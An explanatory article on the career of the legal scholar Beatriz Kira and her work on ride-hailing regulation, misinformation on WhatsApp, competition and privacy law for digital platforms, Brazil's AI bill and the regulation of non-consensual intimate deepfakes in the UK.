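# Beatriz Kira: career and work on platform, competition and AI regulation

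## São Paulo, 2010 to 2018: legal training and InternetLab

Beatriz Kira is a Brazilian legal scholar who teaches law at the University of Sussex, in England. She studies how law should govern digital platforms and how public authorities can check the economic power of technology companies. Since 2023 she has also studied how to regulate artificial intelligence. Most of her work compares Brazil with the United Kingdom and the European Union. She also teaches part-time at Insper, a university in São Paulo, whose staff page, *Beatriz Kira*, lists her fields as platform governance, content moderation (how platforms decide which posts to remove or restrict), competition law and digital trade.

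Kira trained at the law faculty of the University of São Paulo (USP). The best account of these years is the editors' note in Zanatta, de Paula and Kira's book on the sharing economy, *Economias do Compartilhamento e o Direito* (2017). In 2013 she went on exchange to the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich on a German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD) scholarship. She also worked as a research assistant for a Brazilian network of scholars who study law empirically. By 2017 she had begun a doctorate at USP in economic law, the branch of Brazilian law that deals with the state's role in the economy, and was also taking a master's degree at Oxford. Coursalytics' *Beatriz Kira*, a page in a commercial directory of executive courses, dates her law degree to 2010–2015 and the start of her doctorate to 2017.

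In 2015 Kira joined an exchange programme in two government offices. One was the Ministry of Justice's legislative affairs secretariat, which worked on draft laws and gave the ministry's opinion on bills. The other was the legal office of the Casa Civil, the ministry that serves the president directly. That office advises the president on whether to sign bills.

In Brazil's Congress, a bill from a senator starts in the Senate; one from a deputy, the president or a citizens' petition starts in the Chamber of Deputies. Committees examine it first, and on many subjects their vote is final unless a tenth of the house's members ask for a vote of the full house. An ordinary law needs a simple majority with more than half of the members present. The second house then reviews the text. If it rejects the bill, the bill fails. If it makes changes, the bill returns to the first house, which makes the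 final decision on those changes. The president then has fifteen working days to sign the bill or veto all or part of it, and Congress can override a veto with an absolute majority in each house. Most bills face no deadline in Congress, so a text that one house has passed can wait years in the other.

### InternetLab

Kira's first extended research post was at InternetLab, a non-profit research centre on law, technology and human rights in São Paulo. Dennys Antonialli, Francisco Brito Cruz and Mariana Valente, all researchers with ties to USP, founded it in 2014, the year Brazil enacted the Marco Civil da Internet, its framework law on the rights of internet users and the liability of online services. In InternetLab's bilingual yearbook, *ANUARIO ILAB 2016 e 2017* (2017), the three directors explain that the university's bureaucracy left them too little room to influence policy. They chose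 to treat research as a form of advocacy because they believed that judges and legislators who knew little about the technology would listen to people who brought them data.

InternetLab has received some of its funding from companies it studies. It lists the Ford Foundation and Luminate as its institutional funders for 2025, WhatsApp as a project funder, and Google, Meta and TikTok among its former funders. This does not discredit the research, but it is relevant to readers of InternetLab's work on platforms.

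Sources give Kira's job there different titles, though they appear to mean the same post. The 2017 book lists her as coordinator of the "conjuntura" area (roughly, the current state of affairs). The yearbook translates this as "Head of Research, Policy Watch", and Coursalytics lists her as "Head of Policy Research" from 2015 to 2018. Her area followed court rulings, bills and government decisions on the internet, in Brazil and abroad, and published a free weekly bulletin, the *Semanário InternetLab*. The yearbook also lists a column on court decisions, published in the newspaper *O Estado de S. Paulo*, as part of her area's work. By October 2017 the centre had published more than 70 of these columns and counted over 500,000 readers across three years.

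Most of the reports published under her name in this period are about Uber. With Rafael Zanatta and Pedro de Paula, two colleagues on the centre's sharing-economy project, she wrote a 2015 study for the Chamber of Deputies on how to regulate the app. In January 2016 the three submitted a comparison of city rules to a public consultation in São Paulo. The comparison became their chapter in the 2017 book.

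### The book on "sharing economies"

The book came out of a project that InternetLab ran from 2014 to 2016 with Ford Foundation funding. Its editors thought Brazil had few academic studies on the subject and little exchange between lawyers and other disciplines. They also thought the concept was muddled, partly because newspapers reproduced foreign stories about the "sharing economy". To reduce the confusion, Zanatta and colleagues use the plural "economies" to distinguish on-demand services such as Uber from an older idea of people pooling resources and producing things together online, which they trace to Yochai Benkler, Lawrence Lessig and Juliet Schor.

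Carpooling apps such as BlaBlaCar let a driver who is already making a trip split the cost with passengers, while Uber organises paid rides on request. In 2014 Brazil's land transport agency classed any paid carriage of people without official permission as a clandestine service, so even drivers who only shared costs risked having their cars seized.

The first of the book's three parts is theoretical and covers trust, reputation and markets in which a platform serves two groups of users. It opens with an essay by the American sociologist Schor, which Kira translated. The second part covers the consumption of goods and services, including transport, platform labour and Airbnb. The third covers shared production, such as locally generated energy and free software. In a preface, the USP law professor Diogo Coutinho uses the ideas of the economist Joseph Schumpeter to interpret the collection,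 arguing that law shapes the economy and that economic change in turn reshapes the law. The chapter after Kira's own is by two of Uber's lawyers in Brazil, who argue that ride-sharing makes better use of cars already on the road.

### How megacities answered Uber

Kira, Zanatta and de Paula wrote their chapter while Uber's legality was in dispute. In April 2015 a São Paulo judge ordered Uber's app suspended after taxi drivers' associations complained of unfair competition and unlicensed work. The case later ended without a ruling on the merits because the claimants lacked standing. The underlying question was whether Uber's service counted as public or private transport. A federal law of 2011 reserves paid "public individual transport" for taxi drivers, but a law of 2012 also recognises private motorised transport. Uber argued that its service was private because nobody can hail its drivers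 in the street.

Politicians were also divided. Two bills in the Chamber would have required official authorisation for such services or restricted them, while a bill in the Senate would have given them a legal framework. São Paulo's city council passed a ban, which Mayor Fernando Haddad signed. In December 2015, his administration then opened a consultation on a decree that would let the apps operate and charge them for using the streets.

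The authors thought the debate should not be about whether to ban or allow ride-hailing, and asked what comparable cities had done. They began with 34 metropolitan areas of more than eight million people, searched the press for new ride-hailing rules, and kept the 21 where they found rules that governments had passed or proposed. Ten were Chinese or Indian: Shanghai, Beijing, Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Tianjin, Delhi, Mumbai, Calcutta, Chennai and Bengaluru. The others were Seoul, Manila, New York, Los Angeles, Chicago, Mexico City, Bogotá, Paris, London, Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo. Because the Chinese and Indian proposals were national, the 21 cities covered only 13 legal systems.

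To sort the rules, the authors adapted a scheme from research on taxis.

| Type of rule | Purpose | Older examples | Examples that came with the apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Sustain the market and keep state control over it | Licences, caps on vehicles, fixed fares | Sharing trip data with the city, storing data on local servers |
| Quality | Protect the passenger | Vehicle standards, driver training, criminal record checks | Driver ratings, data protection, tools for reporting violence against women |
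| Market conduct | Deal with effects on the rest of the city | Limits on where and how drivers find passengers, working hours | Levies for public transport, incentives to serve poor districts, quotas for women drivers |

Regulators first had to decide how to classify services like Uber. In 2013, California created a new legal category, the "transportation network company", for firms that use an app to connect passengers with drivers of private cars. The Philippines adopted the term, citing California, and Chicago and India created similar categories. Paris, Bogotá and Rio instead placed these firms in existing categories.

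Only Bogotá, under Colombian national rules, had an explicit formula for limiting the number of cars. Officials survey drivers and passengers, then divide the kilometres driven with a passenger by the total kilometres driven. If the result is below 80 per cent, they treat the market as oversupplied and admit no more vehicles. For example, a fleet whose cars average 200 kilometres a day, 150 of them with a passenger, scores 75 per cent, so it cannot grow.

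The authors were most interested in the market-conduct rules. Mexico City took 1.5 per cent of each fare for a fund for taxis, mobility and pedestrians. Chicago required companies to serve neglected neighbourhoods and limited drivers to ten hours in any 24. São Paulo's draft went furthest. Companies would buy credits for each kilometre driven, and the city could raise or lower the price to steer cars away from congested areas and towards poorly served ones. At least 15 per cent of the credits would have to go to rides with women drivers.

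The authors rejected their hypothesis that California's rules would spread more or less intact. Cities shared many worries, but their solutions differed widely, and attention was moving from the number of cars to the effects on the city. The authors saw São Paulo's draft as a sign of a maturing debate, though they doubted whether the city could monitor company data in real time. Transport for London had decided against collecting such data routinely because of its volume.

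The paper is useful as a catalogue of options, which was its aim, but it is weaker as evidence of a trend. It leaves out cities that had simply applied old laws against the apps, such as Jakarta, where the transport agency called Uber illegal. Its remark that prohibition mattered little to the cities in the study therefore partly reflects how those cities were chosen. It also relies on Google Translate for the Chinese draft, and several of the texts it covers were only proposals. London had already dropped one of them, a compulsory five-minute wait before each ride, in January 2016. The general reluctance to cap numbers did not last either, as New York froze most new licences for ride-hailing cars in 2018.

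Later events in Brazil were largely consistent with the paper's position. Haddad issued his decree in May 2016 and kept the charge per kilometre. The Chamber passed a federal bill in April 2017, the Senate amended it that October, and the Chamber settled the final text in February 2018. President Michel Temer signed it in March. The law left regulation to the municipalities, within national minimum requirements such as insurance and criminal record checks. In 2019 the Supreme Federal Court held that cities could not prohibit the service outright.

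### Rules in advance, enforcement afterwards

Nearly everything in the table above is *ex ante* regulation, which binds a firm in advance, whether or not it has done anything wrong. For example, a driver must pass a record check before the first trip. The taxi associations' lawsuit was *ex post*, since they asked a court to stop conduct that they said already broke the law. With *ex ante* rules, everyone knows what is required and harm can be prevented, but legislators have to guess which conduct will matter, and a bad guess can shut out a useful newcomer. *Ex post* enforcement makes it possible to examine closely what a firm did and what effect it had, but it is slow, and the firm's rivals may have left the market by the time a decision arrives.

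Competition law mostly works in this second way, and in Brazil the Administrative Council for Economic Defense (CADE) enforces it. Under a 2011 law, CADE's investigators look into cartels and abuses of market power, and a tribunal of seven members decides the cases. The tribunal can order a company to change its conduct and fine it up to 20 per cent of its turnover in the line of business concerned. CADE also reviews large mergers before the companies may complete them, but this review covers one transaction at a time and puts no standing duties on a company that grows without acquisitions.

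CADE's economists reported in 2015 that Uber had mostly attracted new passengers and had taken few rides from taxis, which undercut the associations' case. Vinicius Marques de Carvalho, CADE's president from 2012 to 2016, wrote the book's chapter on trust and reputation with Marcela Mattiuzzo. Kira later worked for CADE as a consultant. The University of Oxford's staff biography, *Dr Beatriz Kira*, gives no date for the consultancy, but Coursalytics puts it in 2018, the year she left InternetLab.

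## Oxford and University College London, 2017 to 2023: elections, platform power and online speech

Kira moved to Oxford before she left InternetLab. The Oxford Internet Institute, a university department, lists her as a master's student from October 2017 to September 2018. In June 2021 she was finishing her doctorate in economic law and political economy at USP while working as a senior researcher at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. She stayed at the school as a postdoctoral researcher and, according to Insper, taught law and public policy. The University of Oxford also lists research she did for the Institute of Applied Economic Research, a Brazilian federal research body.

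### Misinformation in the 2018 election

At Oxford, Kira worked with the Computational Propaganda Project, a group that studied political manipulation on social media. In October 2018, the group studied Brazil's presidential election, which Jair Bolsonaro won in a run-off against Fernando Haddad.

Two days before the first round, Machado, Kira and colleagues (2018) reported in *News and Political Information Consumption in Brazil* on the political news people were sharing on Twitter. Users shared more professional political content than "junk news", by a wider margin than in any other election the group had studied. Bolsonaro's supporters spread the widest range of junk sources, but supporters of Lula and Haddad shared them most often. Hashtags for Lula and Haddad also had the most high-frequency tweeting, which can be a sign of automation, though enthusiastic people also post a great deal.

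WhatsApp was the more important channel and much harder to study. It had 120 million active users in Brazil, and its end-to-end encryption prevents outsiders from reading private conversations. But researchers can join public groups, which are open to anyone with an invitation link. For *A Study of Misinformation in WhatsApp groups* (2019), Machado, Kira and colleagues collected 298,892 messages from 130 of these groups in the weeks around the two rounds of voting.

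The team sorted links by the kind of news source they led to, using categories developed from the links themselves. One category was junk news, meaning sources that deliberately publish or collect misleading or false information and present it as real news. The team then devised a second set of categories for a sample of 200 videos and images. A later paper on India, *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025), summarises the finding that misinformation spread in the Brazilian groups and relied heavily on visual metaphors.

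These 130 groups cannot represent Brazilian WhatsApp as a whole. Nobody has a complete list of groups from which to draw a random sample, and people who join an open political group probably differ from people who only chat with relatives. The study also cannot show whether anyone believed the messages or voted differently because of them. DFRLab's *#ElectionWatch* pointed out that encryption made it almost impossible to get the figures needed to test many commentators' claim that WhatsApp had helped Bolsonaro to win.

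Public groups may also receive material late. The paper on India cites research which found that much content reached WhatsApp "tiplines" before it appeared in data from large public groups. A tipline is a number to which users forward doubtful messages for fact-checkers to examine. In 2018, a Brazilian tipline run by a project called Comprova collected about 100,000 messages. Burgos's *What 100,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about misinformation in Brazil* gives as the typical example a genuine photograph of ballot boxes, taken out of context to allege fraud. Classifying news links would miss such a photograph, so the 200 images and videos in the Oxford study are important, even though the sample is small. Tiplines are also biased, because people send in only what they already doubt.

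Later researchers have worked on a much larger scale. *From Fake News to Real Protests* covers 13 million messages from 1,444 political groups between July 2022 and January 2023, a period that includes the next presidential election and the attack on government buildings in Brasília. It found considerable coordination in how news messages were spread, and 26 per cent of those messages came from misinformation sites. By then WhatsApp had limited forwarding and begun to label messages forwarded many times.

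### CADE and its "expired lenses"

In July 2018, during her Oxford course, Kira and Diogo Coutinho, who had written the preface to the InternetLab book, published an article in the legal news outlet *JOTA* on the difficulties of applying antitrust law to the internet. The article's title translates as "New wine in old bottles".

*Ajustando as lentes*, which Kira and Coutinho published in CADE's journal in 2021, three years after Kira's consultancy for the authority, examines how CADE had handled digital platforms. It looks at "theories of harm", the explanations an authority gives of how a merger or a practice could damage competition and hurt consumers. Traditional theories depend heavily on price. For example, to decide which products compete with each other, an authority may ask whether a monopolist could profitably make a small but lasting price increase, usually of 5 or 10 per cent.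 If too many customers would switch to another product, that product belongs in the same market. The test does not work for a free search engine, because a 5 per cent increase on a price of zero is zero.

Kira and Coutinho therefore want CADE to consider four other kinds of harm. A platform may collect more personal data than its service needs, which amounts to overcharging. It may lower quality by weakening users' privacy. It may reduce choice and innovation, for example by buying a young rival and discontinuing its product. Or it may favour its own services over those of companies that depend on it (self-preferencing).

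The authors searched CADE's files for terms such as "digital platform" and found 28 relevant cases decided between May 2012 and September 2020. Seven touched on the newer theories: four of the 24 merger reviews and three of the four conduct investigations. Those three investigations all concerned Google. In the fourth, which arose from the dispute over Uber, CADE examined whether taxi associations had used abusive lawsuits and threats or violence to keep a competitor out.

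When Microsoft bought LinkedIn in 2016, CADE looked at the companies' shares of online advertising and customer-management software and cleared the deal without conditions. It did not discuss whether Microsoft could use Windows to promote LinkedIn over other social networks. The European Commission examined this and approved the merger only after Microsoft made commitments. CADE went further when Brazil's largest banks wanted to set up a credit bureau together, making them promise to keep supplying data to rival bureaus on equal terms.

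Kira and Coutinho compare CADE to someone looking at digital markets through glasses with expired lenses. With such lenses, the authority can miss real dangers and can also overlook features of a platform that make a deal harmless. They think CADE could fix much of this case by case, without waiting for Congress, although they accept that some problems need new legislation.

The count is useful, but it does not show that better theories would have changed many results, as the authors acknowledge about the mergers. In the Google Shopping case, for example, CADE's tribunal used the right theory when it considered whether Google had favoured its own price-comparison service, the same conduct for which the European Commission had fined the company. The members disagreed about the evidence, splitting evenly over whether the conduct had harmed competition in Brazil, and the president's casting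 vote closed the case without a penalty.

### Where competition and privacy meet

Kira's main Oxford paper on economic power, *Regulating digital ecosystems* (2021), deals with personal data. She wrote it with Vikram Sinha and Sharmadha Srinivasan, who worked at the IDFC Institute in Mumbai. The three argue that competition law and data protection law overlap so much that authorities should apply them together.

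A digital ecosystem is a set of linked services run by one company, whose power comes partly from the links. Under competition law, authorities usually define a single market and then measure a company's strength in it. The paper gives Android, Google's phone operating system, as an example of what this approach misses. Through Android, Google can dictate terms to both app developers and handset makers. An authority that studies apps and handsets separately may not see that the same product gives Google its leverage over both. Data strengthens such links because a company can combine data from several services to enter or dominate the market for another.

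More competition often means better privacy, but not always. The paper sets out four combinations.

| Competition | Privacy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | The search engine DuckDuckGo attracts users by promising not to track them |
| Better | Worse | A dominant company has to share its data with rivals, so more firms hold people's personal details |
| Worse | Worse | Facebook lets people use its network only if it can combine their data from other sites and apps |
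| Worse | Better | Apple restricts tracking by other companies' apps but exempts its own |

Kira and colleagues regard the last combination as the most complex. With iOS 14, Apple made other companies' apps ask permission before tracking users. They argue that fewer users would agree, so advertising in those apps would earn less and some developers would start charging. Apple takes 15 to 30 per cent of app fees, so its income would rise while its own apps gained a price advantage. Users who had paid for apps would have a reason to stay with Apple, because they would have to buy them again if they switched to Android. Part of this argument comes from Sokol and Zhu, and it was still largely a prediction when the paper came out. In 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million for how it had introduced the permission system. The paper raised a similar concern that Google would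 strengthen its advertising business by blocking third-party cookies in Chrome, but Google dropped the plan in 2024.

The paper proposes letting competition authorities use data protection law as a standard. Germany's authority had already done so in 2019, when it held that Facebook abused its dominant position by combining users' data without valid consent under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In merger cases, an authority could require the companies to keep their databases separate, but this would require years of monitoring. The paper notes that no competition authority had yet blocked a merger on privacy grounds.

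Sceptics such as Manne and Sperry doubt that privacy is a matter for competition law. Kira and colleagues answer that the sceptics assume people can make an informed choice about their data, when privacy policies are often vague and companies can change them at will. The sceptics also consider privacy too subjective to measure. Kira and colleagues reply that judging consumers' preferences from prices involves guesswork too, and that data protection law already says which practices are acceptable. This is a good answer where a company has broken that law, but it helps less where a dominant company makes its service less private while staying within the rules, because the company has then done nothing wrong by that standard.

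The EU's Court of Justice later accepted much of the argument in its July 2023 ruling in the Facebook case. It held that a competition authority may consider whether a company has breached the GDPR, provided the competition authority cooperates with the data protection authorities.

### Rules for digital ecosystems

That same month, Kira turned from enforcement to the design of new rules in *Rethinking Regulation for Dynamic Digital Ecosystems* (Kira, 2023). The paper begins with the example of seat belts. Cars reached British roads in the 1890s, but manufacturers did not have to fit front seat belts until 1965, and wearing them became compulsory only in 1983. Digital services change much faster than cars did. If regulators take too long to understand a product, their rule may take effect when the product no longer matters, or it may burden newcomers and protect established companies.

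Kira adds three more difficulties. Nobody can be sure which innovations will last or what harm they will do. Ecosystems cross borders, so it is often unclear which country should act. They are also complicated, because suppliers, distributors and platform operators depend on one another but want different things. Regulation based mainly on a company's size does not account for how these parts interact, or how an advantage in one service can feed back into another.

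She proposes co-regulation, which combines state rules with contributions from the companies themselves. Her main example is a Japanese law that took effect in 2021. It sets general duties for large online marketplaces and app stores, such as disclosing their terms to the businesses that use them, and leaves the companies to work out the details. The companies report each year to the government, which publishes an assessment. She also cites proposals in the UK and Australia for codes of conduct written for particular companies under principles set by law.

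Kira also wants rules to be easy to revise. She mentions Nicolas Petit and Thibault Schrepel's suggestion of provisional measures that a regulator can adjust once it sees their effects. Another option is a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out a product under supervision. Because one practice can raise questions of competition, privacy and consumer protection at once, she wants regulators to work together, as they do in the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum.

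Flexible rules, such as a code that a regulator can revise, provide less legal certainty than fixed ones. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) gives the largest platforms, called gatekeepers, a fixed list of duties. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own services above those of rivals, and both sides can read that rule before a product launches. Companies that help to write the details of a flexible code may also write them in their own favour, and the largest companies have the most lawyers for this work.

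Kira does not answer this objection directly. She mentions legal certainty only as a problem for companies that face different laws in different countries. Her point about speed suggests a partial reply, since a precise rule about an obsolete product is certain but not very useful. In the British and Australian proposals, the principles in the law would also limit what a regulator could put in a code. But the article is only six pages long, and she does not say who should decide when a company's own version of its duties falls short.

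In 2024 the UK passed a law that lets its competition authority set requirements for individual companies, close to the model she described. Japan kept its 2021 law, her main example of co-regulation, but in 2024 added another for smartphone software that lists things the largest companies must not do. The Japanese government evidently wanted firmer rules for at least part of the market.

### From markets to speech

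Kira wrote the ecosystem article as a research fellow in law and regulation in the Department of Political Science at University College London (UCL). Oxford Talks still listed her at the Blavatnik School in December 2021, when she spoke there about supervising the economic power of technology companies. At UCL she joined the Online Speech Project, later the Digital Speech Lab. Tech Policy Press describes it as a multidisciplinary project on governing the "digital public sphere", with money from UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder.

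This brought her back to the subject of the WhatsApp study, now as a legal question. Competition law can stop a platform from shutting out its rivals, but it gives little guidance on which posts the platform should remove or how users should be able to appeal, and both questions would remain even in a market with five social networks.

*Desafios da regulacao digital parte 1* (Kira and Coutinho, 2023) opened a series in *JOTA* for Brazilian readers on the regulation of large platforms. Kira and Coutinho chose these platforms because of the companies' economic and political power and how central their services are to daily life. One of the first problems they raise is how a law should define a digital platform and which duties should follow from that definition.

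In May 2023 the messaging service Telegram sent its Brazilian users a message attacking a bill on platform regulation, and a Supreme Court judge ordered it to send a retraction or face suspension. Coutinho and Kira (2023) wrote about the case later that month in *Nem tanto ao mar, nem tanto à terra*, whose title is a Portuguese saying about avoiding extremes. Kira moved to Sussex the same year and kept her affiliation with the UCL lab.

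## Sussex from 2023: Brazil's AI bill and intimate deepfakes

Kira signed the ecosystem paper from UCL in July 2023 and an article on Brazil's AI bill from the University of Sussex that December, so she moved between those dates. Her Sussex post appears in sources as both "lecturer" and "assistant professor", which are two names for the same job. The speaker page of CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection, lists her as "Lecturer (Assistant Professor) in Law". Lecturer is the traditional British name for the first permanent rank of university teacher, and assistant professor is the nearest American equivalent. She also remained a research associate at Oxford's Blavatnik School.

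### The jurists' bill

In February 2022 Brazil's Senate appointed a commission of legal experts to draft a law on artificial intelligence. The Chamber had passed a short bill of general principles the year before, and the senators wanted a more detailed one. The experts consulted researchers and civil society groups, and in May 2023 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, introduced their draft as Bill No. 2338/2023.

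Kira's article about the bill, *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence* (Mendes and Kira, 2023), came out thirteen days after EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act. Her co-author, the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes, had been the commission's rapporteur, the member responsible for the text. The article is therefore partly a drafter's defence of the bill.

Mendes and Kira think Brazil needs such a law because automated systems can deepen its inequalities of income, race, gender and region. They report that 90 per cent of the people arrested through facial recognition in Brazil in 2019 were black. That figure comes from a monitoring network, the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, which knew the race of only 42 of the 151 people it counted. The figure points to a serious problem, but the sample is too small to give a national rate.

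The bill combines a risk-based approach with a rights-based one. Under the risk-based approach, a company's obligations grow with the danger that a use of AI poses. A spam filter needs little supervision, a system that screens job applicants needs much more, and the law bans a few uses outright. Under the rights-based approach, the people affected get rights that they can enforce themselves. If a bank's AI system refuses someone a loan, for example, risk rules might have required the bank to check the system for discrimination before using it, but they don't directly help the applicant, who needs to be able to find out the reason for the refusal and have a person reconsider it.

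The bill's risk-based half closely resembles the EU's AI Act. Both texts follow the OECD's definition of an AI system, list similar high-risk uses and prohibit practices such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people on their behaviour and treats them accordingly. Mendes and Kira say the rights-based half sets the bill apart. Anyone who deals with an AI system would have a right to information about it. If the system has a significant impact on a person or produces legal effects, that person could also contest the result and ask for human intervention. They call this "informational due process", by analogy with the right to a fair hearing.

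The same reasoning led the drafters to include civil liability, the rules on who pays for damage. Under the 2023 text, the supplier or operator of a high-risk system would be liable even without fault. For other systems, the law would presume fault unless the company disproved it. These rules would help victims, who can rarely see how a system works, let alone prove that somebody built it carelessly.

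### Brazil's "own path"

Mendes and Kira say that Brazil is seeking its own approach with the AI bill. They reject the idea that it is a legal transplant or a product of the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to spread to other countries. Critics call the bill EU-inspired and weak on enforcement.

The Brazilian rights look more original than they are when compared only with the AI Act. Europeans already had similar rights under the GDPR, which lets people contest certain fully automated decisions and obtain human intervention. Brazil's data protection law also provides for a review of automated decisions, but in 2019 President Bolsonaro vetoed a requirement that a human carry it out. The bill would therefore give Brazilians some rights that Europeans already had under the GDPR. The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, also contains a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions.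 The bill's liability rules are better evidence of an independent approach, because the EU left liability to a separate directive, which the European Commission abandoned in 2025.

The critics have a point about enforcement. The 2023 bill left the government to choose the responsible authority and capped fines at 50 million reais per infringement, about €8 million at the exchange rate of late 2024. Under the AI Act, fines for the worst violations can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Brazilian bill also lets people go to court rather than depend on the regulator, and Brazilian prosecutors and consumer associations regularly bring collective lawsuits. It is hard to know whether court action would be enough against a large technology company before anyone has tried it.

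### Pontes's text and the missing rules

In the article, Mendes and Kira most sharply criticize a rival version of the bill, proposed in December 2023 by Senator Marcos Pontes, who had been Bolsonaro's science minister. It left out the chapters on governance and on the rights of people affected. It also dropped algorithmic impact assessments, in which a company examines what harm a system might do and how to reduce it. Mendes and Kira call these assessments the foundation of any risk-based approach. Their objection is convincing even for someone who prefers lighter rules, because a law cannot match duties to risk unless someone is required to assess the risk.

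Mendes and Kira also thought the jurists' draft needed rules for generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, and more detail on how people could use their new rights. They wanted measures against discrimination in training data and a discussion of AI in social media, including the systems that recommend posts. The EU had left these systems off its high-risk list because its Digital Services Act already covered them. Brazil had no equivalent law because its platform bill, No. 2630/2020, had stalled.

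Mendes and Kira end the article by arguing that decisions about how much AI risk is acceptable need public and democratic scrutiny and should not be left to companies alone. They cite the recent turmoil at OpenAI, whose board had dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, within days. But the bill itself gives companies a large role, because the supplier makes the first assessment of its system's risk. The authority can reclassify the system later, though only if it has the staff and information to notice a mistake.

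### What the Senate passed

On 10 December 2024 the Senate passed a version of the bill by its rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes. Mendes and Kira had hoped he would produce a better text, and his version met many of their wishes.

| Subject | Mendes and Kira, December 2023 | Senate text, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rights | Keep them and specify how people can use them | Keeps rights to explanation, contestation and human review for high-risk systems |
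| Impact assessments | The foundation of risk-based rules | Requires them for high-risk systems |
| Civil liability | Part of the rights-based approach | Relies mainly on existing civil and consumer law, but lets judges shift the burden of proof |
| Generative AI | Add rules on transparency and data | Adds duties for developers, labels for synthetic content and payment for copyright holders |
| Recommendation systems | Debate AI's role in social media | Leaves them off the high-risk list and reserves the subject for a separate law |

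The last row shows their clearest defeat. An earlier draft had classed recommendation systems as high-risk, but Gomes removed them as a concession to senators who saw the clause as indirect platform regulation. The liability chapter also lost much of what made it distinctive. The Senate put the data protection authority in charge of coordinating the regulators but kept the low limit on fines.

Mendes and Kira correctly predicted that the AI bill would spend a long time in Congress. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported that the Chamber was still drafting its own text and that Motta wanted to reach an agreement with the Senate first. That is sensible, because the Senate will make the final decision on any changes. In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento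 do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections.

Copyright is still one of the contested subjects. At a debate in August, experts and government representatives wanted the law to protect journalism and authors without holding back innovation, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026). On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). A new Congress takes office in February 2027, but the bill will not lapse, because the Chamber's rules exempt bills that come from the Senate.

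### Intimate deepfakes

Mendes and Kira included synthetic media among the topics they wanted Brazil to discuss. In 2024 one form of it, the non-consensual intimate deepfake (NCID), became the subject of Kira's main work on AI. An NCID is a sexual or intimate image of a real person made or altered with AI without that person's consent. That January, fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across social media, and one post on X received about 47 million views in the 17 hours before its removal.

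Kira presented her argument at Sussex in April and published it that year in the journal *Computer Law & Security Review*, with a subtitle that refers to "the insufficiency of the UK Online Safety Act". She also wrote a shorter version, *Deepfakes, the Weaponisation of AI Against Women and Possible Solutions* (2024), for the legal blog Verfassungsblog.

She argues that a fake does the same kinds of harm as a real intimate image. The victim loses privacy, dignity and control over how others see her sexually, and may suffer anxiety or depression. Such images also harm society by making sexual activity without consent seem normal, and they may discourage women from running for public office. Viewers may believe that a fake is real, and it can humiliate the victim even when they know that it is not. The case for removing it is therefore hardly affected by the possible objection that the loss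 of privacy is different because a fake reveals no true secret. In Kira's view, AI has made almost anyone a potential victim, because an abuser no longer needs an intimate photograph.

Kira cites an industry analysis of 14,678 deepfake videos to show that women are the main targets. Of those videos, 96 per cent were non-consensual intimate content, and all the material examined on the five leading deepfake pornography sites targeted women. Dempster and Bokhari, in *The new face of online abuse*, attribute the count to DeepTrace, a firm that sold deepfake detection tools. The count dates from 2019, before image generators were widely available. It is good evidence that early deepfake videos were overwhelmingly sexual, but it cannot show what proportion of today's AI images are abusive.

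### How the Online Safety Act works

The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023. In *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for Members of Parliament, Woodhouse (2026) explains that the Act applies to search engines and to "user-to-user" services, on which people share content with one another. A social network must assess and reduce the risk that its users will come across illegal content, and remove such content quickly when it learns of it. For a list of "priority" offences, it must also take proactive steps to keep the content from reaching users.

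The regulator, Ofcom, publishes codes of practice with measures companies can take to comply. It judges whether platforms' systems are adequate and does not tell them which posts to delete. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to have a site blocked in the UK.

According to Kossowska's (2024) summary in *Sussex AI Seminar X Beatriz Kira*, Kira objects that this approach relies on platforms' own policies, which often treat synthetic media inconsistently. Platforms also focus on removing images already online, which does little for a victim once thousands of people have seen them.

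The first part of the objection is weaker now than when she made it. The Act had already made it a crime to share an intimate image, including a deepfake, without consent, but this was not yet a priority offence. The government announced in September 2024 that it would become one, and the duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025. Platforms must now act against these images whatever their own rules allow. Their policies still matter for material outside the criminal definition, such as a degrading fake of a fully clothed woman.

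### What the platforms' rules said

Kira compared the content policies of three major social media platforms. Their rules on child sexual abuse material clearly covered artificial images, but their rules on adult content were ambiguous. TikTok, for example, banned behaviour that "harasses, humiliates, threatens, or doxxes anyone" (doxxing means publishing someone's private details). A moderator could apply this to an intimate deepfake, but the policy mentioned neither intimate images nor AI.

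Enforcement was uneven too. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, had taken up two cases of AI-generated nudes of public figures. Meta removed the image of an American woman. It automatically closed a user's report about the image of an Indian woman after 48 hours without review, and the image stayed up. Kira thought this might reflect a difference in the resources platforms devote to richer and poorer countries, though two cases are not enough to establish that. In July 2024 the Board held that both images broke Meta's rules and asked the company to make those rules clearer.

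Her first remedy is for platforms to treat real and synthetic content alike. They should prohibit every intimate image published without the consent of the person shown, and apply all their other rules regardless of how the content was made. She does not want a separate policy for AI images, because moderators would first have to decide whether an image was real, which is difficult and makes no difference to the victim. She praises Meta for promising in 2024 to remove content that broke its rules "regardless of whether it is created by AI or a person". She also wants victims to have priority channels for reporting.

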